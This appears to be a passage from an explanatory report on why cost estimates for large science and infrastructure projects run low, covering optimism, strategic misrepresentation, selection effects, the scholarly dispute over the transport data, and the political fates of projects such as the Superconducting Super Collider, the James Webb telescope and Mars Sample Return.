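Francis Collins, the director who cancelled the children's study, had led the genome project from 1993. He did not design the children's study, so the comparison is little evidence about his management, but it does show how different the two tasks were. Recruiting and visiting families takes staff time, which rarely becomes much cheaper. Once researchers had enrolled a family, they also could not wait for better methods, because they had to collect data during the pregnancy and then follow the child for 21 years.

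Skipping the difficult cases would also have damaged the children's study much more than leaving out the most difficult stretches of DNA damaged the genome sequence. The study's designers wanted the results to apply to all American children, which called for a probability sample, in which every birth in the country has a known chance of selection. Such a sample has to include families who are hard to find. In 2012 NIH proposed a cheaper method, recruiting through the doctors of particular health plans, but acknowledged that the children would then no longer represent the country.

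### An observatory and a laboratory

The National Ecological Observatory Network (NEON) measures ecological change with sensors, aircraft and field samples at sites across the United States. The National Science Foundation (NSF) budgeted $433 million for its construction. By September 2015, NEON Inc., the nonprofit that ran the project, had spent about $285 million and completed civil construction at 48 of 82 sites. Jim Olds, who directed NSF's biology programs, testified that the project was on course to run about $80 million (18 percent) over budget and finish up to 18 months late (Olds 2015, *Testimony of Dr. Jim Olds*).

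NEON also had many repeated units, but its designers had to make the same instruments work in very different places and combine the results in one data system. Olds listed problems including late engineering designs, slow procurement and poor coordination between teams. NSF noticed trouble as early as January 2013, but after replanning in August 2014, NEON Inc. still reported that it could complete everything within budget. NSF learned the size of the problem only when it reviewed the costs in June 2015.

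NSF had a "no cost overrun" policy, so it had to either cut NEON's scope or cancel the project. It cut urban sites, movable towers, some data products and a set of stream experiments. A statement from the House Science Committee (2015) rightly described the result as "less science for the same price tag". If NEON had then finished on budget, its official overrun would have been zero, although the original design would have cost about $513 million. Anyone who compares only budgets and final costs will miss overruns that a sponsor has offset by shrinking the project.

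Some of the cuts were postponements. NSF dropped certain sensors because newer technology could replace them once the network was running, an approach similar to the genome project's. NSF also removed the project from NEON Inc. and brought in Battelle, a large research contractor, in 2016.

The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Kansas, a high-security laboratory for dangerous animal diseases, had less room for such choices because its builders could not delay the secure walls until cheaper ones became available. Its estimated cost more than doubled, partly because the government strengthened the design against tornadoes and leaks after safety reviews. Those protections count as overrun, like the crossings in Los Angeles.

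### When waiting lowers the bill

A program can save money by waiting for prices to fall, but it risks them falling more slowly than expected. Suppose it needs 1,000 units that cost $1 million each in the first year. The planners expect the price to halve every two years, but it might halve only every three years.

| When the program buys | Total if the price halves every two years | Total if it halves every three years |
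|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 in year 1 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| 100 a year for ten years | $331 million | $437 million |
| 200 a year in years 6 to 10 | $99 million | $209 million |

Waiting saves a lot of money in either case, but it makes the budget depend on the price forecast. If prices fall more slowly than expected, the program that buys everything at once has no overrun, the one that buys steadily exceeds its budget by 32 percent, and the one that waits five years needs more than twice its budget. The genome project took this kind of risk, and in 1998 it was still waiting for part of the improvement it needed.

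These savings also depend on the number of units staying the same. Suppose a program buys 100 units at $1 million each in the first year, then doubles its purchases every year while the price halves every two years. In the eleventh year it buys 102,400 units at about $31,000 each. The price has fallen by 97 percent, but annual spending has risen from $100 million to $3.2 billion. At this rate of price decline, spending rises whenever purchases grow by more than about 41 percent a year.

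Annual US funding for the genome project rose fivefold between 1990 and 2003, or about 3.6-fold after inflation, even as sequencing became cheaper. Total spending stayed near the estimate because the human genome has a fixed number of letters, and the project could end once researchers had read them. Companies that buy AI chips have no fixed amount of computing to finish, so cheaper computing may not reduce their spending.

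## Why are the first estimates too low?

First estimates would be too low on average even if every estimator were honest and competent, because governments tend to choose the projects that look cheapest. Optimism and deliberate understatement lower the estimates further, and untried technology, added scope and interrupted funding raise the final bill. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about how much each cause matters. The best statistics come from roads and railways, because governments have finished hundreds of them. The evidence for space projects is mostly interviews and audits.

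### Optimism

Optimism bias is the tendency to expect one's own project to go better than similar ones did. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a version of it, the planning fallacy. According to Flyvbjerg's *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2005), planners imagine how a project will succeed and overlook the ways it could go wrong, so they unintentionally underestimate its cost.

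A planner can underestimate the cost of a project even after correctly estimating the most likely cost of each part. Suppose a telescope has ten parts. Each has a 90 percent chance of costing $100 million and a 10 percent chance of costing $300 million because something goes wrong. An engineer who budgets the most likely cost of each part will ask for $1 billion. But the chance that all ten parts go well is only 35 percent, and the average total cost is $1.2 billion. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that the World Bank calls this way of budgeting the "EGAP principle", short for "everything goes according to plan".

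*NASA's Challenges to Meeting Cost, Schedule, and Performance Goals* (2012), a report by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, draws on interviews with 85 people about missed budgets. It found a culture of optimism at every level, from senior management to front-line engineers. Every project manager the auditors asked said their project had been a success, whatever it had cost. The auditors also read the plans of seven projects, which all defined technical success clearly but did not define success in terms of cost or schedule.

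The Mars Science Laboratory, which carried the Curiosity rover, shows how optimism gets into a budget. Its senior managers came from the team behind two earlier, very successful rovers. They accepted the project's own low estimates and gave less weight to independent assessments that it needed more time and money. The mission missed its 2009 launch window, had to wait two years for the next one, and cost $900 million more over its life cycle.

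Managers also told NASA OIG about the "Hubble Psychology," the expectation that NASA will find more money for a project in trouble and that people will forget the overrun if the science succeeds. In 1977 NASA expected Hubble to cost $200 million. It cost about $1.2 billion, and people now regard it as a national treasure. Given that history, a manager who expects NASA to provide more money may be right, so part of what NASA calls optimism is a response to incentives.

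Interviews can't show how many dollars of an underestimate are due to optimism, and interviewees would rather admit to optimism than to dishonesty. The best sign of real optimism is that estimators believe their own figures. If they do, their private estimates match the published ones, and they reject warnings from outsiders, as the Curiosity managers did. Optimistic estimates should also be too low even when nobody gains from a low number.

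### Deliberate understatement

Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately stating low costs or high benefits to get a project approved. In their 2002 study of 258 transport projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that it explains the record better than honest error does. They found large differences between types of project:

| Type of project | Average overrun | Standard deviation | Projects studied |
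|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 29.9 | 167 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 62.4 | 33 |
| Rail | 44.7% | 38.4 | 58 |

The standard deviation measures how widely individual projects spread around the average, in percentage points.

The researchers concluded by elimination that incentives explain the low estimates. A low estimate helps a project win approval, and the penalty for being wrong is usually small. They ruled out technical error because it should not make 86 percent of estimates too low. If the cause were inexperience or poor methods, estimates would have improved over time. Yet the study found no trend across the 111 projects with a known year of decision, or across the 246 with a known year of completion. Costs exceeded estimates by about as much as they had 70 years earlier. Optimism could produce errors in one direction, but the researchers thought it implausible that a whole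 profession would stay optimistic for 70 years without learning. They called their conclusion a significant step but said explicitly that it was not final proof.

Some planners have also admitted to distorting forecasts. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on US transit projects. They told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost estimate and raised the expected ridership for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the real figures came in, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. A planner quoted in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) said that planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to say so, because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. These accounts show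 that some people lie about costs, but they come from a small number of cases, and Wachs described most of his evidence as circumstantial.

Some of the people Wachs interviewed defended low estimates as a way to save public money, arguing that contractors will spend whatever a budget allows. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that a false estimate can make a poor project look better than a good one, which wastes far more money.

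Outsiders can rarely tell from a published estimate alone whether the people who made it believed it. When the company behind the Channel Tunnel sold shares in 1987, it told investors in its prospectus that 10 percent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction ran 80 percent over budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues treat this as deception. Investors were certainly misled, but the directors may have first convinced themselves that 10 percent was enough.

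A better sign of misrepresentation is a gap between what estimators say in private and what they publish. Another is larger errors where projects compete for money. Most US highway funds go to the states by formula, so a state highway department has less to gain from a low estimate than a city that wants a federal grant for a railway. Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculate that this may be why roads overrun by less than half as much as rail. But roads are also simpler to build, which might also explain the difference.

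### The lowest of five honest estimates

A sponsor who picks the project that looks cheapest will usually pick one whose cost was underestimated, which leaves a gap in the elimination argument. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) proves that this happens whenever uncertain estimates influence the choice, even if the estimates for all the candidates are right on average. In auctions, economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

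Suppose five teams propose telescopes, each of which would really cost $1 billion. Every team makes an honest estimate with a log error of 0.3. This means that an estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and that about two thirds of estimates fall between 26 percent below the true cost and 35 percent above it. The agency chooses the lowest. On average, the lowest of five draws from a bell curve is 1.163 standard deviations below the center, so:

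1.163 × 0.3 = 0.349

winning estimate ÷ true cost = e^(−0.349) = 0.705

overrun = 1 ÷ 0.705 − 1 = 42 percent

The agency therefore approves a telescope at about $705 million and pays $1 billion. Nobody lied or was optimistic. The winner avoids an overrun only if all five estimates are too high, which happens once in 32 times. More competition makes the problem worse:

| Rival proposals | Typical winning estimate | Typical overrun | Chance of an overrun |
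|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 million | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | $844 million | 18% | 75% |
| 3 | $776 million | 29% | 88% |
| 5 | $705 million | 42% | 97% |
| 10 | $630 million | 59% | 99.9% |

The row for three rivals is close to the results for real transport projects, which overran by 28 percent on average and in 86 percent of cases. The match is partly luck, since a different log error would give different overruns. Still, it shows that both figures from the 2002 study could occur even if every estimator were honest.

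Selection also explains why estimates might not improve in 70 years, since honest estimators whose figures are right on average across all proposals have no error to correct. But sponsors could learn to add a margin to the winning estimate, and selection doesn't explain why they haven't.

The telescope example assumes that all five telescopes have the same true cost. Eliasson and Fosgerau tested a more realistic case with 461 road and rail projects competing for places in Sweden's national transport plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as the truth, added random errors to both, and had a computer choose the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 produced an average overrun of about 15 percent, and errors of 0.5 produced about 30 percent. The effect is smaller than in the telescope example partly because the projects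 differed in merit, so the best ones often won despite the errors. Stricter selection increased the effect. When the computer chose only one project in ten from a larger pool, with errors of 0.4, costs were underestimated by almost 40 percent.

Selection also affects projects with no visible rival, because they have usually survived earlier rounds in which officials dropped other ideas. Eliasson and Fosgerau refute the argument that low estimates prove deception, but they say there is substantial evidence that deception occurs.

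Selection is hard to detect because nobody builds the rejected projects, whose cost estimates should have been too high more often. But among the approved projects, selection should have led sponsors to overestimate the value of the worst ones the most, whereas uniform optimism would have inflated their estimates of good and bad projects equally.

### Untried technology

Estimators price familiar work from past bills, but they have no such bills for a machine that nobody has built. Problems also tend to appear late, when engineers test the parts together and fixing one part affects the others.

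The best statistical evidence comes from private industry. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a RAND Corporation study, used confidential records from 34 companies to examine 44 chemical, oil and mineral plants in North America. How far the technology departed from earlier plants, how well the company had defined the site and the project, and how complex the plant was explained most of the variation in estimating error. Inflation, new regulations, scope changes, bad weather and strikes were not the main causes, although many people in the industry believed they were. More than half of the plants also missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up.

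These companies were spending their own money and had no legislature to persuade, so large underestimates can occur without public politics. Deception is still possible, because managers inside a company also compete for its capital. More important for forecasters, Merrow and colleagues found that planners could identify the risky features long before the expensive engineering began. Even without knowing which valve will fail, an estimator can know that plants with many new processes tend to cost much more than expected.

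NASA OIG gives several reasons why spacecraft costs are especially hard to estimate. Spacecraft combine new technologies that depend on one another, and they need more testing than machines on the ground because repair in space is difficult or impossible. NASA also builds too few of each to learn from repetition. In later testimony, NASA OIG still listed underestimating technical complexity as a major challenge.

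New technology also makes selection more misleading, because it makes estimates less precise. If estimates have a log error of 0.1, as they might for a familiar kind of road, choosing the lowest of five honest estimates leads to an overrun of only 12 percent. With a log error of 0.5, the overrun is 79 percent. The proposals with the least reliable estimates are therefore the most likely to win with a figure that is far too low.

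If immature technology is why first estimates are too low, projects with more unproven parts should have larger overruns, and much of the cost increase should occur during testing. The cost of a second copy of the same machine should be much closer to its estimate.

### Added scope

Projects also cost more because people add to them. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) describes how this works in Sweden, where the government rarely cancels a project once it is in the national transport plan. Each addition has visible supporters, such as residents who want a noise barrier, while the project elsewhere that the money could have funded hasn't been identified and so has no supporters yet. Managers care most about getting the project built and have little reason to look for a cheaper design as long as they stay below the original estimate. Landowners and local governments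 know the project will go ahead, so they can demand improvements in return for their cooperation.

RAND's findings differ on whether scope changes are a main cause of estimation errors. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) listed them among the main sources of error in every type of system it examined, but the later study of 44 plants found that they were not a main cause. This may be because a company building a chemical plant mostly controls the design itself, while the builders of a railway have to satisfy the towns along the line.

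Poor records make added scope hard to identify, even though it consists of distinct items, such as an extra station or a second camera, and the cost of the original parts hasn't changed. According to Eliasson, Swedish planning documents at best note what planners added or removed and rarely state what it cost. Even with good records, someone has to decide whether the project could have done without the addition, as with the Los Angeles crossings.

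### Interrupted funding and waiting teams

Estimators normally assume that money will arrive when it is needed, but legislatures that vote on budgets every year often provide less. Suppose a project needs $100 million a year for five years, of which $40 million keeps the team and its facilities going and $60 million pays for new work. In the first two years, the legislature provides only $70 million a year. The team and facilities still cost $40 million, so new work falls by half, to $30 million a year. Finishing the rest takes four more years at $100 million each. The project ends a year late and costs $540 million instead of $500 million, because the legislature saved $60 million in the first two years but had to spend an extra $100 million in the sixth.

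The example leaves out the knock-on effects of postponed work. If engineers develop a critical part late, they may have to fit it into a design that others have already finished. NASA OIG cites an independent review of the James Webb Space Telescope that found deferring work could double or triple the cost of that work.

Nearly 75 percent of the people interviewed by NASA's Office of Inspector General named unstable funding as one of the most significant challenges. Between 1959 and 2012, NASA received its annual appropriation at the start of the fiscal year only seven times. In most other years it had to start on the previous year's budget. Managers have an obvious reason to blame Congress, and the auditors acknowledge that the effect on any single project is hard to quantify. NASA also causes some of the instability itself, because covering one project's overrun can mean cutting another's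 funding. In fiscal 2012, it moved $156 million from other accounts to cover cost increases on the James Webb Space Telescope, according to Paul Martin, its inspector general at the time.

NASA has to keep paying the team during a delay, whatever the cause, because it can't send specialists home for a year and expect them all to return. Orion's most recent delay added $261 million over seven months, or about $37 million a month. For transport projects, Flyvbjerg reports that each year of delay after the decision to build adds 4.64 percentage points to the overrun, or about $370 million a year on an $8 billion project. That figure probably includes more than the cost of waiting, because technical problems cause both delays and extra work. It is still lower than the cost of keeping a full team for another year, which would be 12.5 percent of the budget for a project that spread its spending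 evenly over eight years. Construction firms can presumably move some of their workers to other sites, so road projects are a poor guide to the cost of delay on a space telescope.

Carrying costs show up as a total that rises by a similar amount each month while the list of remaining work stays the same. If funding caused the delay, the delay should follow a budget cut, not technical trouble.

### Why the average understates the risk

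Each of these causes affects some projects more than others. Suppose that nine out of ten projects overrun by 10 percent and the tenth overruns by 200 percent. The average overrun is 29 percent. A government that builds all ten can set aside an extra 29 percent for each and move the unspent money to the project that overruns by 200 percent. A sponsor who sets aside an extra 29 percent for a single project will most likely have money left over, but has a one in ten chance of falling short by 171 percent of the original estimate.

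A forecaster who relies on a few past projects may not know about the risk of disaster. Someone who has seen five of these projects has a 59 percent chance of having seen no disasters, and in that case would conclude that overruns average 10 percent.

Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed if extreme results are much more common than a bell curve would predict. The Swedish projects clearly show this pattern. Eliasson found that their estimated costs rose by almost 60 percent on average between their first inclusion in the national plan and the point when they were ready to start. But the increase was 20 percent or less for half of the projects and less than 50 percent for three quarters of them, and the most common change was close to zero. Early estimates, like the engineer's budget for the ten-part telescope, therefore seem to be fairly close to the most likely cost but below the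 average, because a minority of projects end up costing far more than estimated.

A standard deviation doesn't capture this. As Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019) point out in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, it gives the impression that overruns and underruns are equally likely. The 258 transport projects had an average overrun of 28 percent, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. On a bell curve with those values, about one project in 200,000 would cost at least three times its estimate. On a lognormal curve, which is lopsided, with the same average and standard deviation, about one in 750 would. Neither curve can plausibly account for the Sydney Opera House, which cost about 15 times its estimate.

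Researchers can also remove the largest overruns from their data by accident. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, dropped 56 of 542 projects from one of its datasets as outliers because their overruns were larger than any in a smaller set it had collected itself. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compare this to designing earthquake-proof buildings without considering the biggest earthquakes. They are right that researchers should remove extreme overruns only if the data are wrong, since sponsors most need to know about the worst cases.

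### The dispute over the transport data

The 2002 study became the standard reference on overruns, but its critics say it misled the field. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) challenged its methods and called the choice between error and lie a false dichotomy. They argue costs grow mainly because projects change as planners and engineers work out the details. In an exchange reported in TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, they named the two camps "evolutionists", who blame changes in scope and definition, and "psycho-strategists", who blame deception and unjustified optimism. They also objected to measuring overruns from the decision to build, and preferred to start from the budget when the contract is awarded, which usually gives a smaller overrun.

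Flyvbjerg and colleagues defend measuring overruns from the estimate at approval, though they accept that the contract budget is the right baseline for judging a contractor. Measuring from that later baseline doesn't always remove the overrun. In an earlier study by Love and colleagues, 55 of 58 Australian projects exceeded their contract budgets. The original sample of 258 projects probably wasn't representative, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues said in 2002, but they report that later datasets of 806 and 2,062 projects confirmed the results.

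Flyvbjerg and colleagues' answer on scope is less conclusive. They accept that scope changes, difficult geology and bad weather raise costs, but say the root cause is planners' bias, because planners know from experience that such things happen and keep leaving them out. This is persuasive against anyone who treats growth in scope as bad luck. But if any growth that planners failed to allow for counts as bias, no overrun could count against the theory. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also repeat their 2002 argument that honest errors would roughly cancel out, but the work on selection had already undermined that argument in 2013.

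As for the false dichotomy, they say that delusion and deception are complementary explanations. This is reasonable, but it differs from the 2002 paper, which rejected optimism as a primary cause and attributed the underestimates to lying.

A second exchange in 2019 added little. In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) dismissed the evidence for the planning fallacy as a product of flawed methods. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that their critics had not responded to 13 of 14 alleged statistical errors.

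Data that track the same projects from one estimate to the next are more useful than either side's rhetoric. In *The cost performance of transportation projects*, Love, Sing and colleagues (2019) collected such data for Hong Kong and used them to argue against the planning fallacy. The Swedish data support part of each side's case. Eliasson found that the final costs of 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022 averaged only 4 percent above the estimates at the government's final go-ahead. Nearly all the growth came earlier, while planners were still working out the design, as Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui would expect. But the government rarely cancelled a project after putting it in the plan, so it had effectively made its choice while the estimates were still much too low, which is what worries Flyvbjerg and colleagues.

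In Sweden, lying by the estimators is a weak explanation for low first estimates. The Transport Administration, which plans and builds the projects, gets its budget from total infrastructure grants, so it gains nothing from a low estimate for any one project. Outside promoters do gain, and the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project in its plans before anyone has assessed the costs in detail.

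Researchers would need to price every change between the first estimate and the final bill, and judge whether planners could have foreseen it, to separate the two accounts. The evolutionists would be right if most of the extra money went to additions that sponsors freely chose later. If most of it went to things the project had always needed, the first estimate was wrong, and researchers would still have to find out whether the planners knew. They could check internal estimates and emails, or compare the first estimate with estimates by people who had nothing to gain from approval. They would also need the estimates for rejected projects to measure selection.

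In the closest thing to a practical test, Norway required outside experts to check early estimates, and overruns then fell radically, according to research that Eliasson cites. Much of the error was therefore avoidable, but the result doesn't show whether it came from optimism or dishonesty, because an outside check would correct both.

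## What happens politically when a science project overruns?

An overrun alone rarely ends a science project. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993 after its estimated cost doubled, but that same year it kept funding a space station whose costs were also climbing, and in 2011 it rescued the James Webb telescope. The outcomes seem to have depended on how much money was still to be spent, who else was paying, and how many members of Congress would lose something if the work stopped.

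### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Super Collider was a planned particle accelerator in a 54-mile ring under farmland south of Dallas. It would have collided two beams of protons at 40 trillion electron volts (TeV), nearly three times the design energy of CERN's LHC. President Reagan endorsed it in January 1987. The main estimates come from two Physics Today articles, *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994) and *Trying Times*, and two 1993 GAO reports, both titled *Federal Research*, one of them from May.

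| Date | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $2–3 billion | First rough figure from physicists |
| 1987 | $5.3 billion ($4.4 billion in 1988 prices) | Estimate at presidential approval |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | Later inflation adjustment |
| January 1990 | $7.2 billion | Redesign by the new laboratory |
| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | Official baseline |
| May 1993 | More than $11 billion | GAO's projection |

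Most of these figures include expected inflation, so delay explains part of the growth. In 1993 the Department of Energy moved completion from 1999 to 2002, according to its Office of Inspector General. The 1991 baseline also left out about $1 billion of related spending, half of it for particle detectors.

Congress had a better forecast before construction began. In *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*, written for the Congressional Budget Office, Webre (1988) checked the department's $4.4 billion estimate in two ways. Going through the components one by one, he got $4.5 billion to $5.1 billion. Then he looked at the four accelerators the department had built in the 1980s. Two had finished on or near budget and the other two had overrun by 64 and 122 percent, so the average overrun across all four was 46 percent. Adding that percentage to the department's estimate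 gave $6.4 billion.

Planners now call this second method reference class forecasting, which means correcting an estimate by the record of completed projects of the same kind. It worked well here, since the 1991 baseline also comes to roughly $6.4 billion in 1988 prices, without the allowance for future inflation. The match is partly luck, because the average came from only four projects and excluded Isabelle, an accelerator that the department had abandoned unfinished. The final projection was higher still. John Herrington, the energy secretary at the time, disregarded the warning, according to Physics Today.

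The first design was cheap partly because its designers had taken risks to save money. They made the pipe that would carry the protons only 4 centimeters wide, which their director called "aggressive". Protons would have to circle the ring about ten million times while it filled, and any that strayed would hit the wall. After new simulations and magnet tests, the laboratory widened the pipe to 5 centimeters, which required more superconducting cable in thousands of magnets. It also doubled the energy at which protons would enter the ring.

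The wider magnets added $300 million, the stronger injector $288 million, and tunnels that would let the beam bypass the detectors $230 million. Together they account for about $820 million of the $1.3 billion increase to $7.2 billion. The rest included realistic wages and manufacturers' profits, and a correction to the earlier assumption that prices would rise by less than 2 percent a year. According to an official 1994 chronology reproduced in RootsWeb's *Super Collider*, many experts considered the magnet and injector changes essential for reliable operation. Those changes therefore count as overrun. The bypass tunnels were closer to added scope, since the collider could have run without them.

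The department resisted the higher figures. Its deputy secretary reportedly told project managers that they would build the machine for $5.9 billion or not at all. A subpanel of the department's physics advisers, HEPAP (1990), then recommended $8.6 billion plus $300 million for detectors. One internal estimate that fall reached $11.8 billion, which the department dismissed as misleading. Representative Sherwood Boehlert of New York accused the department of "clever evasions, wishful thinking, erroneous arithmetic, broken promises and outright lies" at a hearing described in the Los Angeles Times' *Costly Super Collider Angers Panel* (1991).

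### The missing partners

The budget assumed that foreign governments would contribute $1.7 billion. By the end of fiscal 1992 they had given or pledged about $15 million in labor and materials, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992). Part of that $15 million was what the department saved by paying laboratories in Russia and China about half the American price for the same work.

The United States had asked for help after making the important decisions itself. Herwig Schopper, a former head of CERN, recalls in *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015) that European and Japanese representatives asked in Washington whether they could still discuss the machine's design. The leader of the American delegation answered, "the president has decided to build SSC, you join or leave it". The department had also rejected a site that crossed the Canadian border.

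Most of the money could plausibly have come only from Japan, whose officials hesitated partly because they doubted that Congress would keep supporting the project. Members of Congress, in turn, were losing patience partly because Japan hadn't paid. After the cancellation, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary and George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, described this as a downward spiral.

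The shortfall in foreign contributions made the overrun much worse for American taxpayers. Under the 1991 plan, the federal government would pay about $5.7 billion of the $8.25 billion total. By 1993, the department felt confident of only $400 million from abroad. If it received only that amount, Texas paid its $875 million and the total reached $11 billion, the federal bill would be about $9.7 billion. That would be an increase of more than 70 percent in the federal bill, compared with 33 percent in the total.

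### Disputes over management

James Watkins, a retired admiral who became energy secretary in 1989, did not trust academics to manage a large project. He installed an executive from the construction industry over the objections of the university consortium that held the contract. He also sent a department official to Texas. The official built up an office of about 100 people and bypassed the laboratory's director, Roy Schwitters. The project went through four project managers before an experienced accelerator physicist took over in January 1992, according to *The Life of the LHC and the Death of the SSC*, from the American Institute of Physics.

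Even with all this supervision, nobody had reliable accounts. The consortium's contract required a system that compares completed work with money spent, so that managers can project the final cost. Four years after signing, the consortium still didn't have a working system. Its books showed net savings of $2.1 million, but GAO found unrecorded cost increases that would have turned this into a deficit of $19.9 million.

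The subcontractor for tunnels and buildings did have a working system. Its work was 51 percent over budget and 19 percent behind schedule, and at that rate would exceed its $1.25 billion baseline by about $630 million. The department objected that trends so early in a project are unreliable, which is a fair point. The department also had its own staff or the consortium's sit in on GAO's interviews with employees, which is harder to defend.

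Officials planned to protect the budget by removing or postponing parts of the detectors, much as NSF later did with its ecological observatory. Installing those parts afterward could have shut down the collider for up to two years.

### The votes

Voteview, a database of congressional votes, and bulletins such as AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993) record how quickly the House turned against the project.

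| Date | Chamber | For the collider | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | House | 330 | 93 |
| August 1992 | Senate | 62 | 32 |
| September 1992 | House | 245 | 143 |
| June 1993 | House | 141 | 280 |
| September 1993 | Senate | 57 | 42 |
| October 1993 | House | 143 | 282 |

The September 1992 vote was on a whole spending bill that included money for the collider. The House had voted to cancel the project three months earlier, and agreed to fund it only after the Senate insisted.

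In 1993 the House did not give way. The House and Senate negotiators were appropriators who supported the collider, but after the October vote they could not get a bill that funded it through the House. On October 21 they ended the project and redirected its $640 million for the year to shutting it down, as AIP's *It's Over* (1993) reported. By then the federal government had spent $1.6 billion, Texas had spent $409 million, and contractors had dug almost 15 miles of tunnel.

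### Was cost the reason?

Members of Congress said they were voting on the Superconducting Super Collider because of its cost. Representative Jim Slattery, who wrote the amendment to cancel it, told the House, "This vote, in one word, is about money" (AIP, *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding*, 1993). Physics Today also concluded that the prospect of an $11 billion bill was the main reason most members voted to cancel.

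Thomas Kirk, the deputy director who helped close the laboratory, disagreed. At a panel that Raddick covered for the American Physical Society, he said other large physics projects had doubled in cost during design and still received the money to finish. He put more blame on managers who lacked the right expertise and rarely spoke to one another.

Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, historians of the American Superconducting Super Collider, give several reasons why the LHC survived an overrun of more than 40 percent. CERN built it at an existing laboratory, with an experienced team and one project manager throughout. CERN's governing council did not put the project's survival to a vote every year, and it gave scientists in other fields a say before approval. By the time of the overrun, more than 20 nations had committed money. The American project had a new site, a newly assembled staff and a budget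 that Congress voted on every year, and physicists in other fields could protect their own funding only by attacking the project in public.

These explanations overlap with cost more than they seem to. A new site and a new team raise costs, and the lack of partners left the federal government to pay for every increase. The historians themselves list large overruns among the reasons the collider was an easy target.

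Some of the other explanations fit the votes poorly. Physics Today reports that politicians from states that lost the competition for the site turned against the project, but the House supported it by 330 to 93 seven months after Texas won. The end of the Cold War removed national prestige as an argument for the project, and a deficit of about $300 billion made members eager to cut spending. Yet the House faced the same deficit in June 1993 when it saved the space station, first by a single vote and then by 220 to 196, according to AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993). Although the station's cost was also rising continually and its scientific case was rather weak, as Giudice notes, it had foreign partners.

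The collider would probably have survived at $5.9 billion, and might have survived at $11 billion with Japan as a partner. It could not survive both the overrun and the lack of partners in a year when more than two thirds of the 114 new House members wanted to cut the deficit.

### A rescue, a withdrawal and a cancellation

In July 2011, House appropriators proposed canceling the James Webb telescope, citing its cost and poor management. NASA had already spent more than $3 billion on it. Barbara Mikulski, the senator in charge of NASA's budget, represented Maryland, where NASA managed the telescope and astronomers would operate it. That November, Congress gave the project about $530 million for the year and capped its development cost at $8 billion. When NASA's 2018 replanning took the cost to $8.8 billion, the agency had to ask Congress for a higher cap. Congress scolded NASA but raised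 it.

The United States left ITER because of its projected cost rather than an overrun, since construction had not yet begun. Congress stopped paying for American participation after 1998, when the planned reactor would have cost about $10 billion. Europe, Japan and Russia carried on and redesigned the reactor to cost about half as much, and in January 2003 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would return.

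American support remained unsteady after that. For fiscal 2008 Congress cut a planned contribution of $160 million to about $11 million, and Senate appropriators later tried several times to withdraw the United States from the project. ITER survived because no single legislature could cancel it. Its partners could leave, but they would have had to break an international agreement and abandon components that domestic factories were already making.

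Mars Sample Return was NASA's plan with Europe to bring back rock that the Perseverance rover has been collecting since 2021. Planetary scientists endorsed it in 2022, when it was expected to cost about $5.3 billion. A review in 2023 put the cost at $8 billion to $11 billion, and in 2024 NASA rejected the plan because it would cost up to $11 billion and wouldn't return the samples until 2040. In January 2025 the agency proposed two cheaper designs, at $5.8 billion to $7.7 billion, but didn't choose between them.

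Congress's spending law for fiscal 2026 "does not support" the existing Mars Sample Return program, according to the text quoted in Universe Today's *NASA's Mars Sample Return Is Dead, Paving The Way For China*. Congress instead put $110 million into an account called Mars Future Missions. Four senators have since asked for at least $400 million for that account in fiscal 2027, as Foust reports in *Senators seek increased funding for NASA Mars missions*. The House proposed to keep Mars funding flat. In a note to Mars scientists, their advisory group, MEPAG, warns that another planned mission, Skyfall, will need more than the $110 million and that NASA may have to switch off working spacecraft to pay for it.

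The same law is good evidence that projects lose political support when they overrun. According to GAO, the White House had proposed cancelling 19 of NASA's 36 major projects, but Congress kept the agency's funding roughly stable. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* lists missions that legislators saved, including planned missions to Venus and spacecraft at Jupiter and beyond Pluto, but legislators agreed to give up the project whose cost estimate had doubled.

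### Who protects a late project, and who pays for it

Politicians often cite the money already spent on a project as a reason to continue it. Economists usually call this a fallacy, because that money is a sunk cost, which no decision can recover. But spending also lowers the amount still to pay, which is a legitimate reason to continue. In 1993, finishing the Super Collider would have cost about $9 billion more, over four times what governments had already spent. In 2011, the James Webb telescope needed less than $6 billion more, including its operation.

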